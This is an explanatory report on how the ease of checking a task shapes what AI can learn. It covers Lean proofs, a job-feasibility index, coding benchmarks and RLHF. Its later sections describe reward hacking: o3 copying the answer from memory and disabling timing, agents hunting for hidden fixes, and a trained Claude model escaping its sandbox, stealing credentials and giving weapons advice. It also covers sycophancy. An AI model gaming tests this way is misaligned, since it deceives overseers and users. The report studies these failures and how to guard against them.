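| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Smaller is better | People weigh long life, body weight and enjoyment differently |
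| A check takes seconds | A program looks for overlaps and measures the outer hexagon | Illnesses take years to appear |
| Many checks can run at once | Limited only by the number of computers | Each trial needs its own volunteers |
| The check closely tracks real quality | Exact to the computer's precision | Volunteers cheat on the diet, and their health has many other causes |
| It is easy to rank solutions | By length of side | Only if the diets differ by more than chance would explain |

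AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works on problems like the hexagon one by generating candidate solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Developers normally test an AI system on problems it has not practised, to see whether it has learned a general skill. Wei points out that a general skill matters less for an unsolved scientific problem, where a single solution can be valuable even if the system learns nothing else.

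Employers also care about agreement, speed and accuracy when they measure work. The number of checks matters much more in AI training, because a model can only learn from a success if it has one. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the developer can check k attempts, then

chance of finding at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. A program that checks 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding a success, and training can then make similar attempts more likely. An expert with time to check only ten has a 1% chance. Being able to rank solutions also helps, because the model can learn from a slightly better packing even if it is far from the best. When an attempt can only pass or fail, Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems.

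As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI had solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei also says that it would be hard for a benchmark without these properties to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

### Earlier dividing lines

Economists had used other criteria to distinguish work that computers can take over from work they can't. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane separated routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, from non-routine ones. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping, and assist them in non-routine tasks such as solving unfamiliar problems.

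Machine learning weakened this distinction, because a system can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell set out criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The criteria favoured tasks with clear goals, clear feedback and plenty of digital examples. A task was less suitable if it required long chains of reasoning or provably correct answers. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Daniel Rock later used the criteria to score thousands of tasks across American occupations.

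Proving a new theorem is non-routine and requires a long chain of reasoning, and the result has to be provably correct. By most of these older criteria, it would be one of the last tasks for a computer to take over, but under Wei's rule it should be one of the first, provided that someone can check proofs easily.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which can take months. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to choose Lean over similar languages is its library, Mathlib, which already contains a large body of verified mathematics to build on.

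An example on Lean's website proves that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The code first defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number except 1 divides. It then states the theorem and proves it in two cases. If the number is prime, it is its own prime factor. If it is not, some smaller number greater than 1 divides it, and any prime factor of that smaller number also divides the original.

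Lean expands a proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results Lean has already checked. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

Checking formal proofs in Lean comes close to Wei's ideal. Any number of computers can run the check, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker can verify all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Only the fifth property, a graded score, is missing, because a proof either passes or fails. A developer can partly make up for this by splitting a theorem into smaller ones and rewarding each.

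A kernel can have bugs, however. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, a form of reward hacking. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a formal proof that its method is sound if standard set theory is sound. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share the same bug.

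### The results of autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and Lean checked the result. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that if the proofs were correct, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

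Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten additional variables would at least double the minimum time.

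Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the main factor in the new algorithm's running time is

2 to the power of O(n · log log n / √(log n))

Here O stands for multiplication by some constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) replaces c, but it shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed value. It shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and without the constant, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.5 when the number of variables has 78 digits.

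Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments now rest on a false premise, although the problems may still be hard. Lean checked a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

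In November, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI also finished a long search for the fastest way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The time needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to some power. Google DeepMind lowered the best known power to 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. OpenAI then proved that arithmetic circuits, a standard model of such calculations, can do no better. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal.

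The best-known result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Formally, it specifies where a function called the zeta function equals zero.

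The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in about one day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people ran the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One checker took 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

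### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short piece of code seems to state this, but it uses numbers that include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false.

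A mistake like this does little harm, because Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. A developer who let a model write its own statements and rewarded every proof that passed would train it to choose easy statements.

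This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Wei recommends this kind of preparation, but many theorems lack it. For instance, the AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote. When Xena's post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

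A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper.

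### Whether the result matters

A checker accepts any correctly proved theorem, however trivial. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is important to theorists, but it gives programmers no faster way to solve 3-SAT. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

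Universities and research archives also have to decide which results deserve attention, and AI has made results much easier to produce. In Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow says that hiring committees too often count a candidate's papers, and repeats the quip that "Deans can't read but they can count." Some theorists have proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 on, and test how well the candidate understands them.

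arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review, has resorted to a limit on numbers. Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit only two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap and says that AI tools are helping to drive the growth in submissions, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit. The limit reduces the moderators' workload, but someone still has to judge whether each paper is worth posting.

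### An index of what AI can practise

Mathematics is only a small part of the economy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how feasible it would be to train AI by reinforcement learning to do each kind of work in the United States. Its Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index uses O*NET, a government database that breaks 894 occupations into 17,951 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an AI model, scored each task.

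The model first classified each task by whether it could be done mainly by digital means. About 44% of tasks failed this test because they need a body, and they scored zero because the index covers only training in software. The model then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, with 10 the most favourable to training.

The table applies these dimensions to a payroll clerk's task of calculating wages and deductions. The scores are hypothetical.

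| Dimension | What a high score means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 9 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 9 |
| Observability | The necessary information is digital and well organised | 8 |
| Variability | One case is much like the next | 7 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 7 |
| Feedback | It comes often and shows which step went wrong | 8 |
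| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 7 |
| Output | There is a finished product to grade | 9 |

The index for a task is

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

These scores average 8, which gives 7/9 × 100, or about 78. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Data entry keyers have the highest index, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Tasks that passed the gate scored lowest on average for variability (4.4) and verification (5.2), so these seem to be the most common obstacles to training.

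Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched the index to about 94 million records of American jobs. The average score rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. It is 37 for entry-level workers, 43 for mid-level workers and 34 for executives. Physical work lowers the scores of many badly paid jobs. When the researchers compared occupations by pay and seniority together, the index still followed the same pattern by seniority but had no clear link with pay.

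### Where the index departs from older measures

Earlier measures of exposure to AI were mostly based on what existing systems could do. The most cited, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across all occupations, its correlation with the feasibility index is 0.91. But when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out tasks that failed the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.38. It fell to −0.10 with labels from people instead of a language model. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the low scores that both measures give to physical work.

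Power plant operators, railway conductors and air traffic controllers score higher on the feasibility index than on the older measure. Their work involves little text, but instruments measure its results immediately and developers can simulate much of the work. Chief executives and musicians score lower because people disagree about what counts as good work in those jobs. Microbiologists also score lower, partly because their laboratory work is manual.

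Some of the differences are harder to interpret. Mental health counsellors are in the top half of the feasibility ranking and the bottom half of the older one, even though the researchers use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of something experts disagree about. The counsellors' scores are only five to seven points above the occupational median of about 29. The average for all tasks that passed the gate is 52, so counselling looks feasible mainly by comparison with jobs like stonemasonry.

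### How far to trust the scores

The researchers repeated the scoring with two other AI models, and the correlations with the original occupation scores were 0.97. This is reassuring because, in a study they cite, three models applying Eloundou and colleagues' criteria agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels. But agreement between models doesn't show that the scores are right. The original model and the two others learned from similar text, so they could all make the same mistakes about, for example, what an air traffic controller does all day.

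The models' instructions also said that reinforcement learning is most effective where outcomes are verifiable and environments are easy to simulate. The index therefore applies something like Wei's rule to the economy and can't be evidence for the rule. To test the rule, researchers would have to compare the scores with later automation. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), a summary of an earlier version, mentions a relative fall in job openings for highly exposed occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink still list checking the scores against observed automation as a next step. They add that cost, wages and the law will affect whether anyone automates a task that AI could learn.

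The index also weights all eight dimensions equally, which affects the results. Suppose a task scores 8 on seven dimensions but 1 on verification, because experts disagree about the result and there is nothing to inspect. Its index is 68, just below those of the ten highest-scoring occupations, although a developer would have no reliable reward to train with. If the index used the lowest of the eight scores instead of their average, the task would get zero. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulability a prerequisite, yet their index lets high scores on other dimensions make up for a low one on simulability.

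Such lopsided tasks may be rare in practice. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores, so weighting the scores differently might not change the ranking much. But the same model gave each task all eight scores in one response, which could have made the scores more alike.

### Evidence against a strict reading

Some tasks are easy to check but still hard for AI. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the mathematical problems it was given for the October release, although Lean could in principle have checked a proof of any of them. P versus NP is also still open. In the earlier formula, when p is close to zero, there is nothing to reward even with a perfect check. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so these failures don't refute it, but this condition also makes the prediction hard to test, because nobody knows in advance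 which open problems AI can solve.

Easy checking is also of limited use if each attempt is slow or causes damage. Anyone can see whether a plate is clean, yet the job of dishwasher scores zero on the feasibility index. A robot can practise only as fast as it can move, and it will break some plates while learning.

AI has also made progress on work without a clean check. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came with no Lean code. Three of these have been retracted because of a sign error, but seven Lean experts judge in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI has become very good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". An informal proof is still either right or wrong, and a model may have learned to write one partly by practising on problems with known answers. But if skills carry over like this, whether AI can learn a task depends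 on whether some related task is easy to check, and the ease of checking the task itself is a poor guide.

Writing is a stronger counterexample. Writers and editors are highly exposed by Eloundou and colleagues' measure, but hard to train models for according to the feasibility index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe this as work in which a language model saves time but the output is hard to verify. Models learned much of their ability to write before any reinforcement learning, by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human text. A defender of Wei's rule could fairly reply that this prediction is easy to check, because the next word is in the text, but that stretches the rule to cover almost anything people have written about. Developers have since also trained models on users' ratings and on rubrics.

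It is hard to tell how much better AI is at checkable work than at other work, because progress on work that is hard to check is also hard to measure. Alpöge's proof allows one informal comparison. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Wei's rule would predict this contrast, since Lean can check a proof but no program can reliably judge whether an explanation is clear. Another explanation may be that a proof of 17 million lines has no short explanation people could read.

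## Code judged by automated tests

Lean checks that a theorem holds in every case. Programmers rarely have a proof that their software works, so they test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Suppose an online shop needs a function that adds 20% tax to a price. One test might check that the function turns 100 into 120, and another that it turns 50 into 60. These tests take moments to run and give a clear pass or fail, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. They are also closer to the goal than counts of commits or lines of code, because they depend on what the program does. But they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The shop's function could pass both tests and still get the rounding wrong on a price of 9.99.

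### How a passing test becomes a reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers turn the history of public software projects into training tasks. They choose an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has already dealt with, and restore the project to its state just before the fix. The model receives the issue and the old code, reads files, runs commands and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The model does not see the tests, some of which fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.

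In one training step, the model might write eight patches for the same issue. A computer applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests. Suppose three patches pass and earn a reward of 1, while five fail and earn 0. The average is 0.375. A common type of algorithm then calculates, for each attempt,

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The passing attempts get an advantage of +0.625 and the failing ones −0.375. The algorithm makes the steps the model took in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

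The three passing patches earn the same reward even if one is clear and another is too convoluted to change safely later.

### What the tests leave out

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, so a test of it would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

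In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how often such problems matter. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted to a project, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, each with its own tests, from 12 open-source Python projects.

Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

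The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

After the adjustment, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their automated test scores, and their unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Both figures count a patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected, which seems reasonable. METR had maintainers review failing patches for 27 issues and found good work for only one of them.

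The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's standards. Other patches broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The multitask model predicts that training on tests alone leads an AI system to neglect quality. But developers also train AI systems in other ways, and METR's data can't separate the effects.

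The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, though the last two had only one reviewer each. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches, since their own projects had merged them. This would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse by comparison.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it. With better instructions, the agents might also have avoided many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The evidence on whether the gap was growing was weak.

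METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests judged the code and 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update*, used 18 issues from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches and found that none was ready to merge.

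| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Four patches are too few to measure the rates, but the pattern suggests that the test results were a poor guide to the rest of the work. The passing patches were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish one, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers spent on each issue.

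### Newer models and accepted code

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models. Lu and colleagues built the benchmark at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a patch. A patch scores zero if it fails any of these requirements, and otherwise earns points for quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on the full set but 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

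These scores can't be compared directly with METR's because the maintainers chose demanding tasks, and Lu and colleagues report no score for human programmers. A patch can also be good enough to merge without earning every point, so the share of acceptable patches may be higher than the score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

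Acceptance by a maintainer is itself a proxy for how well code works in use. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of the AI agents' merged changes needed a fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's changes. Researchers can measure this because a project's history records who wrote each change, much as Safelite's computer system recorded who fitted each windscreen. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance.

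Maintainers can also accept a patch that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen sped up the main task the researchers timed, but nine made no significant difference or slowed it down.

### Tests that are too weak and tests that reject good work

A weak test accepts bad patches, which makes a model look better than it is. The model looks worse than it is when a test is so strict that it rejects good patches, for example because it requires a particular function name that the issue never mentions.

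The two faults also have different effects on training. Let q be the share of a model's patches that are good, r the share of good patches that the tests reject, and w the share of bad patches that the tests accept. Then

share of rewarded patches that are good = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w]

Suppose the tests reject 10% of good patches and accept 10% of bad ones. On an easy task where half of the patches are good, 90% of the rewarded patches are good. On a hard task where 2% are good, only 16% of the rewarded patches are good, so training mostly reinforces bad work. If the tests for the hard task instead reject half of the good patches but accept no bad ones, every rewarded patch is good. The model then earns a reward in only 1% of its attempts, so the main effect is slower learning.

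Strict tests can also reward memorisation. If the tests require a specific function name, a model that saw the original fix during training may remember that name, while a model that works out its own solution fails if it chooses a different one.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks and that the project discarded 68% of them. The new benchmark's 500 tasks came from the rest. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

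In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description did not mention, so a working patch that used any other name failed.

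In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task was to fix a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, not far above 80.9%, the best score at the time.

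The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, so their code and its later fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular tasks or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later version of the software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

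OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong objected that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

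Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or unclear instructions, and others had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass. The best model's pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 27% of tasks were broken, that model must have passed some of them. It may have submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted, or it may have guessed or remembered what the instructions left out.

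### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or gaming by an AI system, can be very simple. In the online shop example, a model could write a function that returns 120 if the price is 100, returns 60 if the price is 50, and does nothing else. The function would pass both tests but be useless for any other price.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more elaborate, real case, in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program first calculated the correct answer to compare with the output of o3's code. o3's code searched the computer's memory for this answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

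How often models reward hack varies greatly with the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, where o3 did it in every run of one task. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made shortcuts easier to find, but the tasks may also have been harder. Of the people who had taken the same tests for money, METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

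*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates depend on which shortcuts the tasks offer and which ones the researchers look for, so a model with a rate of zero may still take shortcuts.

Gui checked whether models tried to find the original fixes for tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui removed all later versions of the code and blocked access to the internet, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Models searched the project's records for later changes, then its deleted data, and sometimes the rest of the computer. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks.

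Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments where the answer really was available. This is plausible, but the study did not observe their training. It also counted some ambiguous behaviour, such as listing the installed software, which a programmer might do for honest reasons.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can cause reward hacking. The researchers trained small models on number puzzles that offered a way to cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

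### Spread to other behaviour

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking could spread to other kinds of misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) examined this by training a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in, all taken from Anthropic's real training work.

The model learned to cheat. In simulated tests of its hacking skills, it broke out of the restricted computer it was working on, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

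But in tests with no obvious grader, or no high score to gain by misbehaving, the model appeared to behave well. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They conclude that it sought a high score on any task it was doing. Ordinary tests of good behaviour could easily miss such a model. The experiment shows what can happen when developers leave many faulty environments in training. Anthropic did this on purpose here and works to prevent it in its normal training.

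### Which remedies work

Hidden tests catch code that passes only the visible ones. A third test, with a price of 80, would expose the shop's fake tax function. *SpecBench* (2026) applies hidden tests to larger programs. Agents can see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combine those features as a real user might. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, although an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together.

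Hiding the tests doesn't help if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. In METR's study of 18 issues, the agent found the original human patch online several times, and METR had to exclude those runs. Developers also have to protect the program that does the scoring. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the tests ran where the agent's patch could alter them.

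Better tests address the cause more directly. For Cognition's FrontierCode, each task's author tries to pass the tests with a deliberately bad patch, then writes a good patch that differs from the expected one to see whether the tests reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which removes much of the cost advantage of automated checking.

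AI can write tests easily, but often writes poor ones. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined about 86,000 changes that coding agents had made to test files and found that 80% had weak explicit checks or none. One remedy, which FrontierCode automates, is to run an agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests for 17 of 28 patches passed on the old code, so they were not evidence that those patches had fixed anything. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI agent detailed rules for writing tests, which brought its verdicts closer to those of the official tests. Most of its remaining mistakes were rejections of correct work, which do less harm in training than approvals of incorrect work.

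A second model can review a patch or look for signs of cheating, but it is not yet reliable at either. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at reviewing code. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. METR's monitoring model raised many false alarms, though it also found cheating that METR's search for unusually high scores had missed.

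METR warns against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and fixing them.

Telling a model not to cheat did little in METR's experiments. On one task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when told not to, and in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research.

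Changing the instructions during training has worked better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, with added instructions that asked for it, such as telling the model to write code that only passes the tests. The models then picked up less of the bad behaviour and learned nearly as much of the skill the examples taught. This is probably because a model trained this way learns to cheat when asked, rather than by default. The models learned from examples, so the experiments don't directly show how well the method works in reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues recommend it to limit the damage from cheating that other safeguards miss, alongside searching training environments for faults and monitoring what models do in them.

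## Chat assistants trained on user approval

When someone asks a chat assistant whether to leave a job or apologise to a sister, developers have no test to run on the reply, and the results of the advice may take years to appear. Developers therefore measure what people prefer, by showing a person two replies to the same message and asking which is better. This method quickly produces a rating for replies to almost any question, but it records which reply the person liked on reading, which may differ from the one that turns out to help.

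### From choices to a reward

Training takes far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It takes in a message and a reply and returns a score. The usual formula for turning scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

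Suppose a user's message contains a factual mistake. Reply A goes along with it and scores 1.4, while reply B corrects it and scores 1.0. The difference is 0.4, so the formula predicts that 60% of raters will prefer A. If 70% of raters choose A, training moves the difference towards 0.85, the value that predicts 70%.

The developer then uses the reward model as the verifier in reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving the assistant too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In that version, a reply's new probability is proportional to

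old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table shows what happens in the example if the assistant originally went along with the mistake in 30% of its replies.

| β | Replies that go along with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

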